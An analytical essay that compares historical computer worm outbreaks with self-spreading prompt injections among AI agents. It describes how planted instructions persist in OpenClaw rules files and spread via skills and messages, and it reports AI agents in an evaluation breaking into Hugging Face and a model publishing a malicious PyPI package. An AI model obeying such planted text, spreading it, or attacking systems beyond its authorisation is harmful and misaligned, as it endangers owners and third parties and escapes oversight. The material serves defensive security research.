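Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later criticised the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He wrote that "two is little better than one", because South America's potato crops owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties. He is right that preventing an outbreak can take many variants. If machines rebooted once a day at random and nobody patched them, it would have taken nearly 40 equally common variants of IIS to bring Code Red's R below 1, assuming the worm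 could infect only one of them. Stopping Slammer the same way would have taken about 6,000 variants of the database software it infected. But even a few variants can limit the damage. With ten, Code Red would have infected about 36,000 machines instead of 360,000.

A worm that carries several exploits can cancel that benefit. The Morris worm carried compiled code for two types of machine. Spafford notes that it had room for up to 20 files and used only three, though 20 may just have been a convenient limit. He also thought a programmer could have added the missing finger attack for Sun computers within hours. Geer and colleagues themselves point to Nimda, which could spread through any of five flaws. However, Nimda attacked Windows machines, like four of the worms in the table. The people who wrote these worms may have seen no need to attack another system when so many hosts ran Windows,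 and that could change if computers became more varied.

Schneier also objects to the comparison with crops because machines with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. He cites the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Conficker is consistent with his argument. About 30 percent of Windows computers lacked the patch in early 2009, but even 13 million infections would have been only about 1 percent of a billion machines. Most unpatched machines must therefore have been inaccessible to the worm or protected in some other way.

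Spafford, by contrast, wrote that the Morris worm affected at most 10 percent of machines because they ran different operating systems, and that the more uniform network of 2003 let worms spread more widely. The worm's failure at the University of Pennsylvania, where 210 attempts found no susceptible machine, supports his account of 1988. But Conficker infected far more machines than the Morris worm and probably a smaller share of the network. A uniform network makes a larger outbreak possible, but firewalls and patches can still protect most machines.

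Diversity also takes money and skill. Schneier argues that one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each less well, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Weimer (2003), in *Re: CyberInsecurity*, a reply on a security mailing list, wanted companies to put enough resources into protecting a uniform system instead. But he complained that most companies with such systems had taken no countermeasures. None of the six outbreaks allows a clean comparison between a well-run uniform network and a mixed one, so they don't show whether diversity is worthwhile.

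A common platform can help people write a patch sooner, but installing it everywhere may still take a long time. Spafford wrote that the Morris worm was defeated partly because many people knew Unix and could easily share its source code. He warned that switching to incompatible systems would leave fewer people able to help. Berkeley published an interim fix within 13 hours. In the Windows cases, Microsoft had a patch ready before each outbreak, but millions of owners still had to install it.

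In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code in memory, so that an attack that worked on one machine might fail on another. This would add some diversity without requiring anyone to learn a second system. According to eWeek, Geer saw "total vindication" in Microsoft's plans. The scrambling did not end Windows worms, and WannaCry later spread mainly on Windows 7, Vista's successor.

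By 2014 Geer was also concerned about shared components such as OpenSSL, a code library that encrypts internet traffic, according to chicksdaddy's *OpenSSL* on the news site Slashdot. Shai-Hulud's hosts are better described as sharing a component than as sharing an operating system, because developers on different operating systems could install the same infected package from npm.

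## What ended the outbreaks and what kept remnants alive

People may call a worm outbreak over when it stops growing, when it stops doing harm, or when the last copy disappears, and these can happen years apart. WannaCry stopped growing on its first afternoon, but copies were still attacking machines eight years later. Conficker did most of its known harm before May 2009, but the number of infected machines kept rising for another year and a half. The table gives all three endings for each outbreak and their most likely causes.

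| Outbreak | Growth stopped | Most harm stopped | Last copy disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Probably 3 November: overload, disconnected sites, first patches | 4 November: patches | Early December 1988: reboots and patches |
| Code Red, 2001 | 19 July: saturation, then a programmed stop | 20 July, until it returned in August: programmed stop | Unknown, still returning in 2002 |
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | Within about ten minutes: saturation | Within about a day: filtering and restarts | Perhaps by 2023, cause unknown |
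| Conficker, 2008 | About the end of 2010: saturation | May 2009: controllers lost A and B and stopped using C | Not by 2017, despite cleaning and hardware replacement |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 12 May: kill switch | 12 May, wherever the domain answered: kill switch | Not by 2025 |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | By about 23 September: central removal | Gradually: owners and GitHub revoked credentials | Unknown, and the source code is public |

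Code Red, Slammer and Conficker stopped growing mainly because they had infected nearly every machine they could reach. Only WannaCry's kill switch and the deletion of Shai-Hulud's infected packages from npm clearly cut an outbreak short. Both worked at a single point, which was one domain name for WannaCry and one company's registry for Shai-Hulud. The Morris worm is harder to judge because overloaded machines, cut connections and patches all slowed it at about the same time.

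### What each remedy changes

Filtering lowers K, the rate at which an infected machine finds new ones, but only while operators keep the filter in place. It also doesn't stop worms that people carry past it on infected machines. Vern Paxson (2003), in *Obviously they didn't filter 135, 137-139, 445, and 4444 inbound*, told network operators that he knew of several filtered sites where a worm had come in on infected laptops.

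Rebooting a machine clears a memory-resident worm, which raises the removal rate μ, but the machine can be infected again. Patching lowers N, the number of vulnerable machines, though a copy that is already running may survive. Ending an infection for good therefore often takes both steps, and an owner who takes only one may wrongly believe the machine is safe.

A kill switch or a programmed stop does not fix vulnerable machines, so any copy it fails to stop can keep the worm going, as happened with Code Red and WannaCry. Taking a botnet away from its controllers does not change K, μ or N, so Conficker could keep growing after its harm had mostly stopped. Central removal, as on npm, shortens how long an infected package can reach anyone, but a developer with a valid token remains susceptible.

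Replacing old computers removes infected hosts and, if the new ones are immune, also lowers N. This works even if nobody knows about the worm, but it is slow. If computers last four years on average and every successor is immune, replacement alone halves the number of vulnerable machines about every 2.8 years. But new computers are not always immune, and people sometimes undo the improvement by reinstalling an old system.

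There is a little direct evidence that replacing computers shrank botnets. In the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Christmas Botnet Follow-up*, a reader who had seen about 10 percent fewer scans suggested that people had replaced infected computers with new ones over the holiday. But his figures covered a single day, and many office computers would have been off for Christmas, which could also explain the drop.

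### Witty, which destroyed its hosts

The Witty worm of 2004 is the best test of burnout, because it damaged the machines it ran on. According to Kumar and colleagues, an infected machine sent 20,000 packets and then picked one of eight disk numbers at random. If the machine had a disk with that number, the worm overwrote a random block of about 65 kilobytes on it. The worm then repeated these steps.

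Half of the infected machines were inactive 12 hours after the outbreak began. Shannon and Moore believe that disk damage was the main cause and that filtering and cleanup were also important. A news release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) gives the causes more equal weight, attributing the decline to a combination of damage, filtering and patching.

The more even account is probably closer to the truth, because most of the machines had slow connections, which slowed the damage. A machine with one disk overwrote a block only once in eight cycles on average. Shannon and Moore found that 61 percent of infected machines sent between 11 and 60 packets a second. At those rates, a machine would have overwritten between 3 and 16 blocks in 12 hours, or about a megabyte at most. If Windows needed the data on a twentieth of the disk to run, the chance of hitting that part within 12 hours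 would be 14 percent for the slowest of these machines and 56 percent for the fastest. A machine sending at the overall average of 357 packets a second would almost certainly have hit it. The true sending rates were somewhat higher, because the monitors lost packets, but damage alone still would not easily explain why half the machines went quiet so soon.

Blaster, a Windows worm of August 2003, is a useful comparison with Witty because it did not destroy disks. The number of active Blaster machines began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and halved about every 12 hours for roughly four days, so its early decline was about as steep as Witty's. The number then levelled off. A year later, monitors still saw up to 4,100 infected addresses a day, about 4 percent of the peak.

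Destroying hosts made almost no difference to how far Witty spread. At the worm's peak sending rate, an infected machine could find a vulnerable one about every six minutes while most were still uninfected, so the damage would have had to stop the average machine within that time to keep the outbreak from growing. The damage did matter for machines nobody looked after. On the same assumption about the disk, even the slowest of them would have had a 95 percent chance of losing essential data within ten days of continuous running. Neglected machines infected with Witty would therefore eventually crash, instead of sending for years as those infected with Slammer could. Witty shortened its outbreak mainly by destroying the hosts that could have sustained a remnant.

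### Welchia, the worm that patched

Blaster spread through a flaw in the part of Windows that lets one computer call programs on another. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 16 July 2003, and the worm appeared on 11 August. A week later somebody released Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Johanns writes that Welchia was programmed to delete itself from 1 January 2004 and worked only on the English, Korean and Chinese versions of Windows.

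In the growth model, a counter-worm turns vulnerable machines into immune ones without waiting for their owners. It has to spread at least as fast as the hostile worm to reach those machines first, so it creates the same kind of traffic. Welchia searched for machines by sending each address a ping, a short message that prompts a reply. The traffic disrupted several companies, including Air Canada, according to IT Business' *Fear of a white hat*.

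Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the US Navy's antivirus software recognised Blaster and kept it out, but Welchia got in and brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. The Navy had been about to install Microsoft's patch, which it was still testing because earlier patches had caused trouble. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped to run the network, wished the Navy had installed it two days earlier. The patch would have protected the machines against any program that used the flaw Blaster used, not just Blaster itself.

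Nicholas Weaver, a researcher who had studied Slammer, said the incident settled the case against "defensive worms". He cited a report that three quarters of the Navy's network was unusable. Route Fifty's figure of 50,000 PCs would be closer to half, since the contractor had by then connected about 97,000 users. By either figure, a worm meant to help seriously harmed a network that didn't need it.

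Welchia also came too late to affect Blaster's growth, which had ended within hours. It could only reduce the number of vulnerable machines left for the remnant. But more than two years later, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, as Naraine reported in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (2005). These figures don't show how many more copies there would have been without Welchia.

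### Why fast scanning worms became rare

Sasser, in spring 2004, was the last of a rapid series of large Windows worms. A year later Microsoft partly credited its own improvements for the lull, but others doubted this. In Naraine's *Sasser* (2005), Marc Maiffret of eEye pointed out that there had been about five major worms in five years, so one quiet year meant little. He was right at the time, because if worms arrive at random about once a year, there is a 37 percent chance of a year without one. But in the four and a half years between Sasser and Conficker, only one other worm, Zotob, was one that Microsoft later ranked with Sasser and Blaster. At the old rate, the chance of one or none in that time is about 6 percent, so something had probably changed.

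The outbreaks ended even though attackers kept scanning and still had flaws to exploit. *A Brief History of Scanning*, a study by Allman, Paxson and Terrell of twelve and a half years of traffic at one site, calls scanning a fact of internet life. In *Attack Trends*, Schneier counted scanning as 21 percent of the attacks his company saw in 2004, and one of the two most common targets was the Windows component that Blaster had attacked. In the year after Sasser, Microsoft published 32 critical bulletins about flaws that an attacker could use without any action by the victim.

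One change was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, which turned on an improved firewall by default. According to CRN's *Symantec*, the security company Symantec saw a sudden drop in scanning by botnets and thought the service pack and other measures were probably responsible. Of the Blaster infections that Microsoft's removal tool found, 79 percent were on the original version of XP, 21 percent on Service Pack 1, and almost none on Service Pack 2. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* adds that only 3 percent of all the tool's disinfections in March 2006 were on Service Pack 2, although nearly all new computers had been sold with it for some time.

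These figures don't separate the firewall's effect from that of automatic updates, which most people with Service Pack 2 had also turned on. Microsoft said that 200 million customers were receiving patches through automatic updates by May 2005. *MS08-067*, an undated slide deck by Mador, Childs and Misner, shows how much faster patches were reaching people.

| Worm | Systems updated in the first week |
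|---|---|
| Blaster, 2003 | 36 million |
| Sasser, 2004 | 95 million |
| Zotob, 2005 | 127 million |
| Conficker B, 2008 | 409 million |

Part of the rise must reflect the growing number of Windows computers. Conficker still spread because tens of millions of computers can remain exposed even when hundreds of millions are updated. According to the slides, the October 2008 patch was installed on 61 percent of computers worldwide but only 35 percent in Greater China. The slides attribute the gap to the poor reception of Microsoft's licence-checking program a few days earlier. This explanation fits the link between piracy and Conficker infections.

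Home routers also reduced the number of machines a worm could reach. A router that shares one internet address among several computers normally discards connections that none of them requested, so a worm's probes don't reach them. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, listed these routers and personal firewalls among the reasons for the absence of large worms. The mechanism is sound, but neither Bellovin nor eWeek gives figures for how many homes had such a router. Some users undid the protection by forwarding every incoming connection to one computer to make their file-sharing programs work.

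The remaining explanation is that criminals no longer wanted outbreaks that drew attention. According to Scientific American, early worms were a way to win recognition but made little money, while a bank account login could sell for $10 to $1,000. The Register (2004) quoted Hogan of Symantec as saying that mass-mailing viruses drew attention when the trend was towards malware that hid. Maiffret likewise argued that worms prompted people to patch, and that criminals "don't want you patching".

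This explanation is mostly opinion from people who sold security products. It explains why scanning continued without producing outbreaks, which firewalls alone would not explain, but it can't explain why machines with Service Pack 2 so rarely needed cleaning. The evidence is strongest for the service pack and automatic updates together, at least for Windows. Criminals' motives probably mattered too, since they had less to gain from a noisy worm once it could no longer reach most home computers.

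By default, the new firewall blocked the port that Blaster attacked, but Symantec noted that it left the Windows file-sharing port open to the local network. Conficker and WannaCry later used this gap. They attacked file sharing and spread well inside organisations, where an infected machine could reach its neighbours without crossing a firewall.

### Mozi, two years after its takedown

Routers kept worms away from home computers, but many had flaws of their own. Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infects routers, video recorders and similar devices through weak passwords and known flaws. In late 2023 somebody, either its authors or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Many people took this for a complete takedown.

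Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie* (2026), found that the botnet was still active. They recorded infection attempts on unused addresses for ten months of 2025, and for about four of those months they also queried infected devices for their lists of other infected devices. They saw an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022, before the takedown. Because the two studies used different methods, the actual fall may be larger or smaller than it looks, and nobody knows how low the number went between 2022 and 2025.

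The number of devices infected with Mozi stayed fairly stable, but individual infections were short. Half lasted less than 10.5 hours, and the mean was 49 hours. At that mean, keeping 12,501 devices infected would take about 6,000 new infections a day. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers measured each infection only between the first and last time they saw it. But the stable total means that the average infected device infected about one other before it dropped out, so Mozi was close to the endemic state of the SIS model.

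Each new infection gets a new identifier, so a device that restarts and catches Mozi again counts twice. Some of the turnover probably comes from the same devices losing the worm and getting it back.

Nobody appeared to be maintaining the worm. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions of the malware and five sets of instructions in circulation, and no new ones appeared. The most recent flaw it used dated from 2022. They suggest that owners were not patching their devices or that vulnerable devices kept arriving. They think new arrivals best explain a jump in Pakistan in September 2025, when the number of infected sources on one provider's network rose from 4 to 1,014. They ruled out changing addresses as the cause. However, if the provider had stopped filtering some traffic, devices already on its network could have caught the worm at once.

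Mozi also has no central point that defenders could shut down. Every infected device supplies the malware file itself, and the researchers counted nearly 166,000 that did so. Another botnet they watched for comparison relied on seven servers to supply its malware.

The researchers propose targeting 710 unusually well-connected devices. Nearly 97 percent of the other devices had listed at least one of the 710 as a contact, and 83 of the 710 stayed active throughout. Removing them could break up the network that someone might use to send new commands. It would probably do much less to stop infections, because each device finds its victims by scanning and carries its own copy of the malware. The researchers warn that Mozi's creators could revive the botnet, since the devices still follow their old instructions and try to contact a domain that is registered but appears to be offline.

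### What the survivors have in common

Blaster, Slammer, Conficker, the harmless WannaCry variants and Mozi all lasted on machines that nobody maintained. Slammer ran on databases that their owners did not know they had, and Mozi runs on devices that most people don't think of as computers. In the model, neglect keeps μ low, and it keeps N high because nobody patches the machines.

All five could also return to a machine after being removed. Slammer could reinfect a machine that was restarted but not patched. Conficker came back on USB sticks and through weak passwords. Owners sometimes let Blaster back in by accidentally undoing the patch. Jason Garms of Microsoft thought the Blaster infections removed each day in 2005 were reinfections, on computers whose owners had reinstalled Windows from the original discs or gone back to a version without the patch.

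Hosts that stayed infected mostly kept working, so their owners had no reason to investigate. Slammer is a partial exception because it could saturate a connection. But its remaining copies sent far less traffic after 2011 and caused no widely reported trouble.

A remnant can last even though few of its individual infections do. Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks, who tracked Blaster from outside, saw its hosts keep changing as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones. Address records support his account. A year after the outbreak, 73 percent of the small blocks of addresses with an infected machine had not had one at the start, and computers changing address within the same block can't explain that many new blocks. Mozi also persisted through short infections. Matthew Braverman of Microsoft described the remaining Blaster machines as "eternal carriers" that nobody would ever disinfect, but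 that description fits Conficker better, since many of its machines stayed infected for years. Cleaning infected machines faster would have shortened Conficker's survival, but it would do little against Mozi or Blaster unless somebody also closed the flaw the worm exploits.

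## Experiments and incidents with AI that spreads through other AI agents

Mozi and Blaster lasted on machines whose flaws nobody fixed. AI agents have a flaw that no single patch removes, because it comes from the way language models read. A model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the text of a web page as one stream, and it may follow instructions in any part of that stream. Planting instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or web page, is called prompt injection. If the agent can also write emails, posts or files that other agents read, the planted instructions can spread to them.

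All the experiments follow much the same cycle. A message reaches an agent, and the model follows the instructions in it. The agent copies the message into text that another agent will read, and it may also do something harmful, such as sending out private data. A message that exists only in one conversation is gone when the conversation ends, much as a reboot removes a memory-resident worm. To last longer, it has to get into a memory or file that the agent will read again.

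OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, shows how exposed a host can be. It runs on its owner's computer, connects to messaging services and can run commands. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it typically has its owner's privileges and that its main session runs outside a sandbox by default. Malicious instructions can reach it through files, photos or search results. Each time it starts, it loads several text files that describe its character and rules, and it can edit those files. Owners can also add skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26 percent of about 31,000 publicly available skills.

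### Three demonstrations from 2024

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm targeting email assistants that use a language model to answer or forward messages. The researchers named it after the 1988 Morris worm because Cornell students had developed both. In one version, the assistant stored incoming emails and looked up relevant ones whenever it wrote a reply. If it retrieved an email containing the worm's instructions, its reply carried those instructions along with private data. In the other version, instructions hidden in an image made the assistant forward the message immediately. The researchers tested the worm with Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that can read images. They wrote the email application themselves and ran it on virtual machines, using their own emails.

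Cohen and colleagues later repeated the work with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. At that rate, the reproduction number R would exceed 1 only if an infected assistant wrote to more than five uninfected ones before somebody cleaned it. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless ones. An office that handled 10,000 harmless emails a day would get about 150 false alarms.

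*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied teams of agents in which only the first agent reads outside material. It compared malicious prompts that told each agent to pass them on with ones that did not. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the prompts without copying instructions often failed to get past the second agent. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo more often tried to comply and made a mistake.

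Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The prompt reached everyone in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns on average, and everyone in a town of 50 after about 11. Five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, as expected with exponential growth. But the prompt spread this way only when it also made agents rate it as an important memory. Each agent recalled just three memories at a time, so without the high rating the prompt dropped out of use and the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. In the growth model, forgetting raised the removal rate until R was below 1. As a defence, Lee and Tiwari marked messages that came from other agents. Neither this nor the existing defences they tried were enough alone, but combining them worked well.

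*Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest simulation, with up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. One doctored image in one agent's memory was enough to infect almost all of them. If an infected agent can infect only its current partner, the number of infected agents can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds. Every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so the population was a monoculture. Gu and colleagues worked out a condition that a defence must meet to contain the spread, but left open how to build a defence that meets it.

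### From test applications to real software

In these demonstrations, researchers attacked applications they had built themselves, but later work targeted products that people use. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports attacks on Google's Gemini assistant in which an email made the assistant reveal the subject of another email. It describes how an attacker could extend this into a worm, but the researchers did not build one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through the code repositories they worked on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms that spread from one agent platform to another, again only in controlled environments.

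*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that carries its own language model and installs it on any machine with a suitable graphics processor. In seven-day runs on a closed test network, it spread to an average of 20 machines. The worm needs other people's computers but not their AI agents, so an AI provider could not stop it by cutting off service. The rest of this section covers replicators that have no model of their own.

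*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a replicator that spreads through other AI agents, using unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026, so the software was a monoculture, although its owners can choose among many models.

The worm spread through a link to a web page, a malicious skill and a direct message in a group chat. A trial counted as a success only if the worm got into the rules file that the agent loads at every start, ran its harmful command after a restart, and then appeared in the agent's answer to a harmless message. The researchers allowed up to three attempts per trial. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials, and the success rate differed greatly between models.

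| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agent passed the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The last column matters most for an outbreak, because an agent could pass the worm on even if the harmful command failed. That column averages 73 percent, so the headline figure of 63 percent understates how readily the worm spread. Repeated attempts also made a large difference, because a model that refuses four times out of five gives its owner little protection if the sender can keep asking.

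The skill was the most successful route, at 82 percent, followed by direct messages at 55 percent and web links at 51 percent. In all 90 further trials, the worm was still in the rules file after five restarts. Restarting an OpenClaw agent therefore does not remove the worm, whereas restarting a computer removed Slammer.

Zhang and colleagues also followed the worm from agent to agent for up to five hops. Skills and web pages carried exact copies, so little changed. In direct messages, each model reworded the instructions, which became vaguer and less commanding. Of these hops, 74 percent succeeded. Older worms did not have this rewording problem, because computers copy files exactly.

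Blocking most system commands stopped the harmful command in every trial but only reduced the share of agents that passed on the worm from 76 to 70 percent. Agents that still passed it on resemble the machines that carried harmless copies of WannaCry and showed no ransom note to alert their owners. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, because any change to the rules file disappeared at the end of the session. OpenClaw already included this option, but none of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had it switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical owners, though nothing suggests that other owners are more careful.

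Written warnings in the agent's own files helped less. The strongest warning, never to change those files at the request of outsiders, cut the success rate from 65 to 37 percent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a larger effect from four changes to a system's design, which cut the success rate of injections among six cooperating agents from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. If R fell in the same proportion, any outbreak whose R had been below about 7.4 would end.

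The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. A separate group developed Hermes Agent, which scans new skills for dangerous code, but an adapted version of the worm still succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials on it. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs. Their agents had almost nothing else to read, whereas real group chats contain many other messages and people who might notice a strange request. Also, none of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

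### Ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested models from all three of those companies. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two were in its fellowship programme, which is relevant because an Anthropic model did best. The researchers used a language model to write texts meant to persuade agents to adopt an idea or carry out an action and then pass it on. They kept the texts that spread well and had the model improve them over many rounds.

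In the first experiment, one infected agent could send messages to five others working on a shared coding project. A text about whale welfare spread easily, and in one run agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing code to translate whale calls. A text that called for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The first agent did much of the spreading itself. When it could reach only one other agent, few texts spread any further, so success in a small team is weak evidence that a text could keep spreading.

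The second experiment tested that directly. Pairs of agents met for a short conversation and afterwards kept only their files. The researchers tried four actions, ranging from saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Most newly infected agents stored the text in the file they load at every start, and these agents infected 55 percent of the agents they met. The other 12 percent stored it elsewhere and infected only 17 percent, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Overall, infected agents passed the text to about half of the agents they met, and the rate held steady over several hops. At that rate, R would exceed 1 only if an infected agent met more than two uninfected agents before somebody cleaned it.

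Results again varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the texts even when they were already in its own file, and it warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the text about AI domination, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Resistance to one kind of content therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, and more capable models are not always safer. Agents spread the texts less when they had a task, often because they worked on it and failed to pass anything on.

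Ideas also changed as agents retold them. After some hops, a text about American dominance had become a note about dependence on a common type of computer. Most of the texts that lasted included a request to be copied exactly. The process that improved the texts arrived at exact copying on its own, and conventional worms use the same solution.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's files stopped the action texts completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning with more than 150 new texts, but none spread beyond one hop. Many warned agents persuaded the infected agent to delete the text.

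This is much better than the worm's 37 percent success rate under the strongest warning in the OpenClaw tests. The two studies used different models and different attacks, and part of the OpenClaw worm's success came from skills. An infected agent still had to persuade its target to install the skill, but the worm then arrived with the installation, bypassing the distrust of messages that the warnings tried to create. The wording of the warnings may also matter. The one in *Mind Viruses* describes the copying itself, and every text of this kind must contain an instruction to copy it, while the OpenClaw warning focuses on changes to files. But the researchers tried to defeat the *Mind Viruses* warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5, so it may work less well on models that follow outside instructions more readily.

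### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number that interacted at the site's peak in the tens of thousands. The site was meant for agents only, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people wrote the files that shaped each agent's behaviour, and that some people bypassed the site's checks to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

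Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that tried to start something self-spreading. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the request in everything they posted afterwards. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably controlled by one person, wrote most of the posts. Some other agents did as the text asked, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and there was no sign that any of them had recruited others.

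It is less clear how much Crustafarianism, a mock religion, spread from agent to agent. It invited agents to install a program that replaced the files describing their character, and activity continued for a while after its main account slowed down. But fewer than ten of the posts with the installation command came from other agents, and the joke was also popular with people, who may have done some of the spreading.

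The researchers built a copy of Moltbook to test their own self-spreading texts, and all but one of these also failed to spread. Agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the texts. The one exception got agents to run a program that overwrote their files. It spread moderately well, but only with Gemini 3 Flash. Self-spreading gives a text little advantage on such a site, because every agent can already see every post, so a spammer can reach them all directly. The search covered only public posts with fairly explicit requests, so it could have missed subtler texts and anything that agents passed on in private.

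### Two incidents in July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents joined the attack after communicating on an unapproved message board.

The way the attack gained participants resembled an infection, but OpenAI had started all the agents itself, so the attack did not take over anyone else's agents. It is also unclear how far the messages caused agents to join, since agents with the same task could have arrived at the same plan separately. Comparing what each agent had read with when it joined would help to separate the two explanations. The agents all depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them all.

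The second incident came to light on 30 July. An Anthropic model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, and a number of systems ran it. Shai-Hulud reached systems the same way through npm, but it then used stolen accounts to publish more infected packages. The systems that ran the PyPI package were all infected from one source, and no further spread from them is known. They were ordinary computers that installed a package, and nothing indicates that an AI agent on any of them adopted the model's instructions.

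### Personas that people copied between chats

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong, described AI personas that needed people's help to spread. Some chatbot users, mainly those using OpenAI's GPT-4o, had long conversations with a persona that talked about consciousness, spirals and its own survival. They posted prompts intended to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats, and saved text they could use to restore their own. Lopez called the persona parasitic because it seemed to use its human partners to spread.

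Her evidence is anecdotal. She collected public posts, many from Reddit, and they cannot show how many people were involved or how often a copied prompt worked. Someone who tried such a prompt and lost interest would have had little reason to write about it. The posts also don't show whether a user would have met a similar persona without the prompt.

The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues give a reason to doubt that personas in different chats resemble each other because of copying. The texts in the experiments were often about consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like the personas that Lopez described. But the language model that wrote the texts used these themes from the start, before anyone had selected the ones that spread best, and so did most other models they tried. The personas may therefore be similar because the models share associations. In other tests, removing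 the themes made texts spread somewhat less well, so the themes may also help a persona spread once it exists.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days after many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. If the personas depended on GPT-4o, retiring it removed most of their hosts at once, which nobody could have done to the machines infected with Conficker. Some personas could have moved to other models through saved text. Nobody seems to have counted the personas before and after, so it is unclear whether they died out or moved. Either way, people did the copying, because the chatbots could not contact one another.

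Nobody has documented a sustained outbreak of AI agents infecting one another in the wild. Crustafarianism came closest, and its spread from agent to agent was slight at best. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for a scanning worm, whose random probes soon hit addresses that researchers monitor. Researchers have no similar way to monitor private chats between agents, so a small outbreak there could go unnoticed.

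## Whether a host-dependent AI replicator would fade or become endemic

Nobody has seen a sustained outbreak among AI agents, let alone the end of one. Most of the ways worm outbreaks ended have a counterpart for AI agents, but how well each would work depends on who runs the agent. A provider-run agent works entirely on a company's servers, while a self-run agent works on its owner's machine. In the strictest case, a self-run agent also uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement. Some agents fall in between because their owners run the agent software but pay a provider for the model.

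| Ending of a worm outbreak | Counterpart for AI agents | Provider-run agents | Self-run agents with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Update to the model or agent software | Provider updates all of them | Each owner has to install it |
| Filtering | Screening what agents read | Provider can screen everything | Each owner has to set it up |
| Kill switch | Suspending accounts | Provider can cut off any agent | There is no account to suspend |
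| Reboot | Clearing the session | Provider can end every session | Owner has to restart the agent |
| Replacing hardware | Retiring the model | Provider sets the date | Owner can keep the old model indefinitely |

### Where the counterparts fall short

A provider can update its agents far faster than Microsoft could get Windows owners to install a patch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such update. The company's own testing found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, so it trained a more resistant model and gave it to every Atlas user. A Windows patch made a machine immune to attacks through one flaw, but a retrained model still follows planted instructions, only less often. In the growth model, such an update lowers K, the rate of new infections, and leaves N, the number of susceptible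 hosts, roughly unchanged.

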